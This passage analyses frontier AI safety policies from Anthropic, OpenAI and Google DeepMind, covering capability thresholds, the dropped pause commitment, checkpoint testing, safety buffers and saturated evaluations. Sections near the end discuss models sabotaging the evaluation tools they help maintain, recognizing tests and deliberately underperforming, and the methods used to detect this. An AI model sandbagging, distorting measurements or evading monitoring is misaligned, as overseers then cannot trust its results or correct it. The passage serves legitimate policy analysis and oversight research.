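By leaving blanks, the companies avoided committing too early to the wrong safeguards, but they also postponed the hardest decision until they had a valuable model and the most to lose from being strict.

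### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. In explaining the change, it described what it had hoped the original would achieve. The thresholds were meant to make safeguards a condition of launching new models, so that staff would build the safeguards faster. Anthropic also hoped other companies would adopt similar policies, which might later become industry standards or laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to use the evidence to persuade companies and governments that the danger was real. It hoped that by the time models reached the highest levels, governments would be helping with safeguards that no company could build alone.

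The first two hopes largely came true. To meet the ASL-3 requirements, Anthropic developed better filters for dangerous questions and answers, and the safeguards as a whole turned out to be affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months, and the ideas influenced legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

The thresholds failed as a public alarm because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, a difficulty it calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models eventually passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers exam-style questions about viruses may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. A lengthy laboratory trial that Anthropic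 supported did not settle the question.

When Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous, it could apply the safeguards anyway under its own rules. It had a harder time persuading others, because such uncertainty is a good reason for a company to be careful with its own product but a weak argument for asking a whole industry to accept new burdens.

The political climate made this worse. Governments had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and economic growth, and discussion of AI safety had made little progress in Washington. Yet security against the most capable state hackers probably required government help, and Anthropic concluded that some of its other planned safeguards might also be impossible without collective action.

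Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to satisfy, but rejected this because it would go against the purpose of the policy. Instead, it chose to change its promises before its models reached those levels.

An argument about competition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) underlies these reasons. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

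### What replaced the old promises

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces the ascending safety levels for future models with a recommendation that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make a "strong argument" that the model will not cause a catastrophe. The table summarizes the four thresholds in version 3.4.

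| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve them | Argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help for well-funded teams to make novel weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
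| AI systems with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Argue that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up | Do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test alignment and safeguards more thoroughly | Argue that neither state-backed users, nor insiders up to the chief executive, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

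Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own industry recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage. The gap between its recommendations and its commitments is wider for novel weapons and automated research, where it only recommends the security against theft by states that its old policy required it to have.

Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promises. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of safety goals, most of them with dates. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress in public and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to reach it. One goal from February 2026 was to find ways around the company's chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic had only moderate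 confidence that it would succeed by the target date of 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with the bounties it had run between April and September. The goal seems to have served its purpose, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

The other document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers the models Anthropic sells and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Anthropic must explain how dangerous it considers them, what protections it has, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If its case depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. At least 200 employees see the full text,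 so they can notice if the public version is misleading.

The chapter on misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the argument. Anthropic lists as one of the argument's limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

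Anthropic has since revised version 3 four times. Its policy page describes the first three revisions. In April, Anthropic clarified the threshold for automated research and added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, it revised the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article of 12 November, still linked to that version.

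### The dispute over the dropped pause

Anthropic called its old policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 has no such sentence. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's promises as a result. Anthropic had let the public believe that the commitment was binding, and these critics felt misled.

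The objection is that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. If the company can rewrite the promise as that time approaches, the promise never constrained it, and the employees, lawmakers and rivals who relied on it were mistaken.

The timing gives the critics some support. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, and described this as a minor revision. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only one threshold, close to the higher of the two.

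However, Anthropic would not have had to pause even if it had kept the lower threshold. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic had just published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, although it judged the model to be below the threshold. The more important loss was at the higher threshold, where the old policy called for security against states.

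In a post that Williams and Freund quote, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes the move away from implied promises to pause as the biggest change in the new version. He stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, considers the highest level of security impossible at present, and sees little prospect of sufficient regulation. Anthropic adds that the old rules gave it a bad incentive to find that its models had not crossed a threshold, since crossing one could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause.

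Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more favourable. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used an exception for competition, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk. The third option, which they think was the best, was to drop the promise openly and publish more information. Losing the promise also troubled them less because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

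That last reason partly supports the critics' point. If informed observers never expected Anthropic to keep the promise, it was worth little even before February 2026. But leaving a promise in a published policy while ignoring it can be worse. The critic of OpenAI's framework says that OpenAI promised in 2023 to have independent auditors check its test results and to test versions of its models specially trained for misuse, but ignored both promises. OpenAI then dropped the audit requirement in 2025. Anthropic at least announced its change and gave reasons that outsiders could dispute.

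Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They say it could have promised a minimum budget or number of staff for the Roadmap, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain level. They worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They also argue that if the real obstacle is competition, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

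*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law with five elements, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

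A company can evidently hold models back without having promised to. But this was a pause in general release, which leaves a developer free to train models and use them internally. Outsiders also couldn't have predicted the pause from the policy. Under the old rules, they could identify at least some of the evidence that would require Anthropic to stop.

### A threshold met by expectation

The first serious test of version 3 came from the threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up progress. It defines a dramatic speedup as a doubling of the normal rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation and seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

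Twice the rate means as much progress in one year as in two ordinary years. Suppose a developer normally triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so that its effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is growth by a factor of 81 in one year, rather than 18. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to reach it, because progress also depends on factors such as the chips available for experiments.

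In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of 2. METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that it was 1.97, according to Zinner. Nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

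On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate statement on the company's website. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

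The policy allows such a decision because its threshold applies if Anthropic should "observe or expect" a doubling. This is better for planning than a threshold that a company can recognize only after crossing it, because a forecast gives the company time to act. Most measures of acceleration lag behind the research that caused it, and Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing the forecasts it had seen.

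Meeting the threshold calls for the measures in Anthropic's own plan, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It does not require the company to stop anything. Under the 2025 policy, a model capable of dramatic acceleration would have needed security against theft by states. It isn't certain that this rule would have applied in November, because the old threshold was worded differently and applied to a model rather than to the company's rate of progress. But within nine months of rewriting the policy, Anthropic was close to the point where the old promise would have been hard to keep.

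### Allowances for rivals

Anthropic's promises had always had exceptions. The first version of its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Williams and Freund explain that the second version had a much wider exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

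Under Version 3, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them in certain circumstances, whereas the old rules began with strong safeguards and let it weaken them if rivals did not keep up. If Anthropic is about to have a model that meets the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that the risk is contained and delay development as needed. It also aims to follow its recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too, and to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar.

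These conditions are hard to meet because a company rarely has clear evidence of what its competitors are training, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have strong reasons to keep their schedules secret. The promise to delay would probably take effect only if Anthropic had a large and obvious lead.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

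OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's was in 2025, because it applies only after a rival has released something. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival, but if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove many of its own and still meet that requirement. Several companies with the same clause could all end up only slightly more protective than the worst developer, each having judged that its own adjustment made little difference. The critic nevertheless likes the clause because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, but doesn't trust the company to remain more protective than the rival.

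Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in February 2025, writing that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies had thus made some of their strongest safeguards depend on one another's behaviour, without agreeing on what each would do.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed such an agreement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that AI should increase people's power over their own lives. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) becomes relative to people.

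*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes two principles proposed by Altman and Brockman. The first is that AI companies should agree on limits to the capability of superintelligence, which they could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it moves past each threshold. Altman and Brockman want shared rules because a careful company otherwise falls behind, the same problem that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy.

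To measure progress, they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is a number that a developer can calculate during training, before anyone has used the model. The thresholds in existing policies are less clear-cut, and testers can argue for months about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. Companies could compare their perplexity results if they used the same test text and corrected for their different tokenizers.

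Perplexity measures danger only indirectly, and OpenAI's figures leave out whatever post-training adds. Two models could be on the same side of a perplexity limit even if only one could break into a company's network. A shared limit might work as a signal to stop and run thorough tests, as effective compute does in some company policies, but it could not replace thresholds for particular abilities.

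Altman and Brockman propose that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't specify where it should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education researcher Stephen Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is harsh on a first draft that OpenAI presents as a starting point, but the proposal binds nobody until someone sets a specific threshold and decides who will check compliance.

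Requiring proof of safety at each threshold usually means requiring a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Westover (2026) describes a further weakness of this approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. In his view, reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. He also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than the driver expects.

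Both objections also apply to the "strong argument" that Anthropic now recommends in place of its old safety levels. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It thinks the best remedy is for third parties, most likely under national regulation, to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Until then, it favors voluntary reviews by independent bodies.

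## Testing unfinished models and leaving a margin

A developer can keep a promise to act at a capability threshold only if it notices in time that a model is approaching the threshold. Developers therefore test checkpoints during training and design the tests to give a warning below the threshold. The distance between the warning point and the threshold is called the safety buffer. It has to be large enough that the model won't reach the threshold before the next round of tests is finished, and ideally not before the safeguards are ready.

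### How a checkpoint test works

Staff first choose which checkpoints to test, because the latest one isn't always the best at everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, reports that some checkpoints did better on tests related to biological and other weapons, and others on tests of hacking or working autonomously. Anthropic tested several and counted the highest score any of them reached. If scores vary partly by chance, this makes the model look slightly more dangerous than it is, which is safer than underestimating the danger.

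The testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only", because a refusal can look like a lack of ability. Refusals also offer little protection if someone steals the weights. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic classed a model as dangerous if extra training and other techniques could bring out a dangerous ability for less than 1% of the total training cost, which is less than $1 million for a $100 million model. Anthropic thought a thief could almost certainly remove the model's safety training within that budget.

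A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining hasn't learned to refuse anything, but it needs some extra training before its scores mean much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and refusing as little as possible before any full assessment.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out the model's best performance. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. In best-of-N sampling, the model makes N attempts and the tester keeps the best. A model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Retries would help a real hacker too, because a hacker can see whether an attack worked.

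Testers can also put the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation on a chip. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical commentary on the Opus 4.6 tests, the model made the kernel 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic reports that this was more than twice the speedup with its standard scaffold, so the standard result must have been below about 214. Anthropic had set its level of concern at a speedup of 100 and equated a speedup of 300 with roughly 40 hours of expert work. The model passed the level of concern with either scaffold, but testers who had only the standard one would have placed it well short of the 40-hour mark.

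Once the model is ready, staff run automated tests, such as multiple-choice questions and short programming or laboratory-planning tasks, which are quick enough to repeat on many checkpoints. Under the 2023 policy, staff could skip the more thorough tests if the model did poorly on the simple ones. This saves experts' time, but if staff elicit an ability poorly in the quick tests, they could skip the thorough test that would have found it.

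The slower studies involve people. In an uplift trial, researchers compare participants who have the model's help with participants who don't. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. To allow time for both, Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier Opus 4.6 checkpoint while training continued. It then compared that checkpoint's automated scores with the finished model's and concluded that their dangerous abilities were similar. The comparison is reasonable, but it becomes less informative as scores approach the maximum, because two models that answer nearly everything correctly can still differ on harder work.

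In one of these trials, participants with the model's help did about twice as well as the others at a creative biology task, but experts judged no plan both highly creative and likely to succeed. In another, on virology laboratory protocols, the groups with the model made far fewer critical errors, but their protocols still contained errors that would have made them fail.

Finally, staff compare all the results with the alert threshold. At Anthropic, specialist teams wrote a report on Opus 4.6, a separate team criticized the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided.

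The 2023 policy set out what Anthropic would do after an alarm. If the next level of security was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue training. If not, it would pause and investigate. If the alarm proved too sensitive, staff would design new tests and update the policy before training resumed. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If it had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them. If Anthropic discovered that elicitation had failed and a model already on sale could pass the tests, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check whether existing uses were safe.

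### How often to test

Developers can't test continuously, so the early policies set intervals. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a run, and also every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains from better post-training and tools. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue during the tests. It expected that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling. Before each run, staff would forecast the model's abilities, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level, but these forecasts were only for information.

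Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (extra training of an existing model). It promised an "adequate" safety buffer without specifying its size. If a model set off the alarm before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests.

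Both companies later loosened these rules. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but extended the calendar interval to six months. Staff began with a quick check, and if neither interval had been reached, no further testing was necessary. When a full assessment was due, they aimed to finish it and reach a decision within about a month. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced its figures with a plan to test its most powerful models "regularly", and more often if progress made the buffer too small.

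| Policy | When to test | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | Every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | Aim of 6-fold |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 (May 2024) | Aim of every 6-fold increase, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate", with no figure |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Every 4-fold increase, or after 6 months of post-training improvements | No figure; an argument that the model is far enough below the threshold, with informal forecasts |
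| Google DeepMind 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly", and after exceptional increases in ability | An alert threshold that staff can adjust |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | No figure |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | Before a new frontier model's first external release, with checks on later versions | An alert threshold that staff can adjust |

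Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish one within 30 days of that decision. The policy sets no interval in effective compute.

### How much time a margin buys

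A margin measured in effective compute gives the developer less time when progress is faster. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, it grows by a factor of g^(t/12) in *t* months. To find how long a margin of factor *b* lasts, set this equal to *b* and take logarithms:

t = 12 × ln(b) / ln(g)

The example in Anthropic's current policy has a baseline of ninefold annual growth, so *g* = 10 is a round figure for ordinary progress. At *g* = 100, the developer makes two years of ordinary progress in one year, and every margin lasts half as long.

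| Growth per year | 4-fold interval lasts | 6-fold buffer lasts | Time left if the alarm comes a full interval late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 100-fold | 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 1.1 months |

The last column describes the worst case under Anthropic's 2023 rules, in which a model only just fails to set off the alarm. Reaching the threshold would then take six times as much effective compute, but staff won't test again until effective compute has grown fourfold. By then only a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, remains. At the ordinary rate of progress, this leaves about two months to complete the tests and prepare the safeguards, unless the company pauses.

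Two months is far less than the twenty months between Anthropic defining its ASL-3 protections and activating them. To last twenty months, a buffer would have to be about 46-fold at *g* = 10 and more than 2,000-fold at *g* = 100, even without allowing for the gap between tests. Tests with so large a buffer would flag models that showed hardly any sign of the dangerous ability. A realistic buffer can therefore give a developer time to switch on safeguards that are nearly finished, but not to develop new ones.

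The faster rate is no longer far-fetched, since it is close to the doubling of progress behind Anthropic's November announcement about automated research.

A company's best model improves in bursts as each run progresses, not smoothly over the year as the formula assumes. Suppose the last model stopped just short of the alarm, and a new 120-day run will finish with ten times its effective compute. With the same chips running at a steady rate, the new model reaches four times the old model's effective compute on day 48 and six times on day 72. If staff start testing on day 48, they have 24 days before the model may cross the threshold, less than the month that Anthropic later allowed for a full assessment. A partly trained checkpoint may be less capable than a finished model with the same compute, which gives the developer some extra time but also makes the finished model's ability harder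 to judge from the checkpoint.

### What Anthropic learned in its first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own rules and found four shortcomings. Its most recent tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, though one reading of the rules required an update. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N sampling. In one area of risk, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

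Anthropic judged that all four gaps posed minimal danger. That is easy to accept for the three days, because the teams used them to improve their elicitation. The missing techniques matter more, because they are well known and require few resources, and any serious attacker would try them. Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have seriously underestimated the models, and it began tracking such gaps.

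The problem with the buffer was the most serious, because Anthropic's methods could not produce a confident estimate of its size. Measuring a buffer requires knowing how much effective compute a model needs to set off the alarm and how much it needs to reach the threshold. Staff can observe the first by testing existing models, but they have to extrapolate the second because no model has reached the threshold yet. This is hard to do across a sixfold gap, since Snell and colleagues could predict an ability only in some cases, and only from models with up to four times less compute. If a supposed sixfold buffer is really twofold, it lasts 3.6 months at *g* = 10 instead of 9.3. Anthropic relied on rough predictions and argued that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but admitted that it might need proper numerical predictions later.

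According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company responded by dropping the sixfold buffer and the 1% budget for elicitation. Testers instead had to match the effort they would expect from a real attacker and estimate informally how further training would affect the results. Anthropic also stopped naming the tests in the policy, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff now had to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough below the threshold.

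Anthropic extended the calendar interval from three months to six because the shorter deadline had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. A rushed test with poor elicitation can be worse than a later one. But the calendar rule was Anthropic's only protection against gains that effective compute didn't capture. The company tracked effective compute during pretraining but had no measure for the effect of post-training, so it used elapsed time instead. Doubling the interval doubled the time in which reinforcement learning could improve a model without triggering a full assessment.

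The 2025 version of the policy had a partial substitute for the buffer. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could choose to limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. This depended on staff being able to tell that the model was close to the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's check after post-training

Google DeepMind now looks for changes in what its models can do. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires staff to fully assess a new frontier model's dangerous abilities before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as a trial with a few trusted testers. For later versions of the model, staff wait until a post-training run is complete, then conduct a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints. They consider factors such as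 the model's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks.

A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and staff also believe that the change could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To help decide, staff may run lighter versions of the tests for dangerous abilities.

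This has an advantage over a rule based on pretraining compute because it checks models after the stage that has produced much of the recent progress. It also spares staff from repeating months of work for a minor update. However, Google DeepMind doesn't specify how large an increase must be to count as "material". General benchmarks could miss a gain in one narrow area, such as finding flaws in software, and the lighter tests that might catch it are optional.

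The timing is another weakness, because a check at the end of a post-training run can stop a release, but by then the weights already exist and could be stolen. According to the framework, the company manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", so staff may well test earlier, but the only fixed deadline for a full assessment is external release.

Google DeepMind can also run its tests more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress is too fast for the existing buffer. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff may conclude that it is still far from the dangerous level and raise the threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was too low, and Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed something similar. But a company that raises the threshold every time a model reaches it will gradually use up the buffer.

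Version 3.1 added another warning stage for some risks, called tracked capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from GovAI, distinguishes these from alert thresholds, which are signs that a model may be nearing a dangerous level. A model at a tracked level could already do significant but less than severe harm, which calls for a proportionate response of its own. The commentary supports the addition but calls the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness vague, and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

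### When models pass every test

Most of Anthropic's tests are what it calls rule-out tests. If a model fails one, staff can be fairly confident that it lacks the dangerous ability, but a pass means only that the test can no longer rule the ability out. A test that every new model passes is saturated, and an alarm based on it doesn't show how much of the buffer remains.

This happened with the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had decided that it could easily rule this ability out if a model scored below set levels on a group of programming and research tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reports that the model only just reached those levels. Anthropic then asked 18 employees, who were among the heaviest users of the model for programming, whether it could do the whole job, and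 none thought it could. The company expected the model to struggle to stay on course for several weeks, exercise judgement and work with colleagues, none of which short tasks measure well.

Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the scores less than three months later. *Special edition* (2026), a newsletter issue about the model, quotes Anthropic's statement that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the next level of autonomy. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees this time, and again none thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with the scaffolds then available or expected soon. Some thought that it already could with a sufficiently powerful scaffold.

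METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, says the company's conclusion rested mainly on this survey. That is weak support for an important decision. Even if the 16 employees had been a random sample, they could all have given the same answer while about one in six of their colleagues disagreed. They were also judging their own employer's model. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so either their experiences differed greatly or they measured productivity in very different ways.

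Still, unlike the automated tests, the survey covered the job itself. Staff who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that short tasks don't reveal. Google DeepMind also allows this kind of evidence for AI research. It doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating that research than it does, so its own experience is a fair guide to what is possible.

Anthropic responded by making the decision matter less. With Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This let the company meet the policy's main additional requirement even when its tests could no longer show which side of the threshold a model was on. The approach worked because the requirement was manageable. A company would find it much harder to act as though a model had crossed a threshold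 that called for security against states.

The same thing was happening in biology, where most of the automated tests for the higher weapons threshold were saturated, so Anthropic relied on the trials with people. It judged that Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but less clearly than it would have liked. In cybersecurity, too, the model solved nearly all the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 attempts at each. It scored 66% on CyberGym, another hacking test, with a single attempt. Staff also saw signs of abilities they hadn't expected until later. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer track progress with its existing cyber tests and began work on harder ones, shortly before Claude Mythos Preview showed a much larger increase in ability.

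The threshold in version 3 of the policy is easier to rule out in one respect. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. But the threshold also covers the rate of progress, which is still hard to measure precisely.

Developers can replace saturated tests with longer tasks, but these take more time to design, run and grade. Staff increasingly rely on AI to keep up. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to fix the software for its own tests and analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to distort the measurements, but thought the risk was low for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that this reasoning is circular, because the model had helped maintain the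 tools that would have revealed such goals. The objection is strongest for the automated tests and weaker for the trials with people and the experience of staff, although AI may have helped analyse those too.

### When models recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a misaligned model two safety levels above the models of that time might be aware enough to hide its abilities from some tests. Its current policy again mentions that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

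When a model recognizes a test, the effect depends on what the test measures. In a behaviour test, a model that usually takes dangerous shortcuts might avoid them because it suspects that someone is watching. In an ability test, recognition does no harm unless the model also decides to hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does, its scores stay below the alert threshold and the buffer gives no warning.

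*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary that quotes Anthropic's account at length, describes how the company looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6. Researchers randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities run on the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained checkpoints. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers, or signs that the model had considered them. A researcher then reviewed the grades of every transcript that scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 for concerning behaviour, thresholds low enough that even faint signs got human review.

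Including partly trained checkpoints was a good idea, because a developer that relies on early tests needs to know whether it can trust them. But a sample of 1,000 transcripts can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model held back in one transcript out of 5,000, there would be an 82% chance that the sample contained no examples. Also, the grader could judge only what the model had written, so it might have mistaken a well-disguised failure for an honest one.

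Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent the idea of being in a test, then repeated several kinds of test. Some forms of misbehaviour became modestly more common. This suggests that the model behaved somewhat better when it recognized a test, and that the ordinary results were therefore slightly too favourable. A small change is hard to interpret, though, because the method depends on finding the right patterns, and suppressing them can disturb the model in other ways.

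Another remedy is to train a checkpoint briefly on the dangerous task itself, with rewards for success, which makes it harder for the model to perform below its ability. This adds time and cost to every test, and it works less well for tasks that are hard to grade.

Developers can also study how people use the model for real work, where there are fewer signs of a test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined trial use by its own staff and by consenting outside users. This evidence comes late because the model must first be capable enough for people to work with, and by then little of the margin may be left.

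## Building safeguards before they are known to be needed

A safety buffer lasts only weeks or months, so staff have to start building a safeguard before any test shows that they need it. If they start too early, the company pays for engineers and computing power and restricts its products while its models are still harmless, and it may build the wrong safeguard. The company must hold back a finished model or release it without adequate protection if they start too late.

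### The best date to be ready

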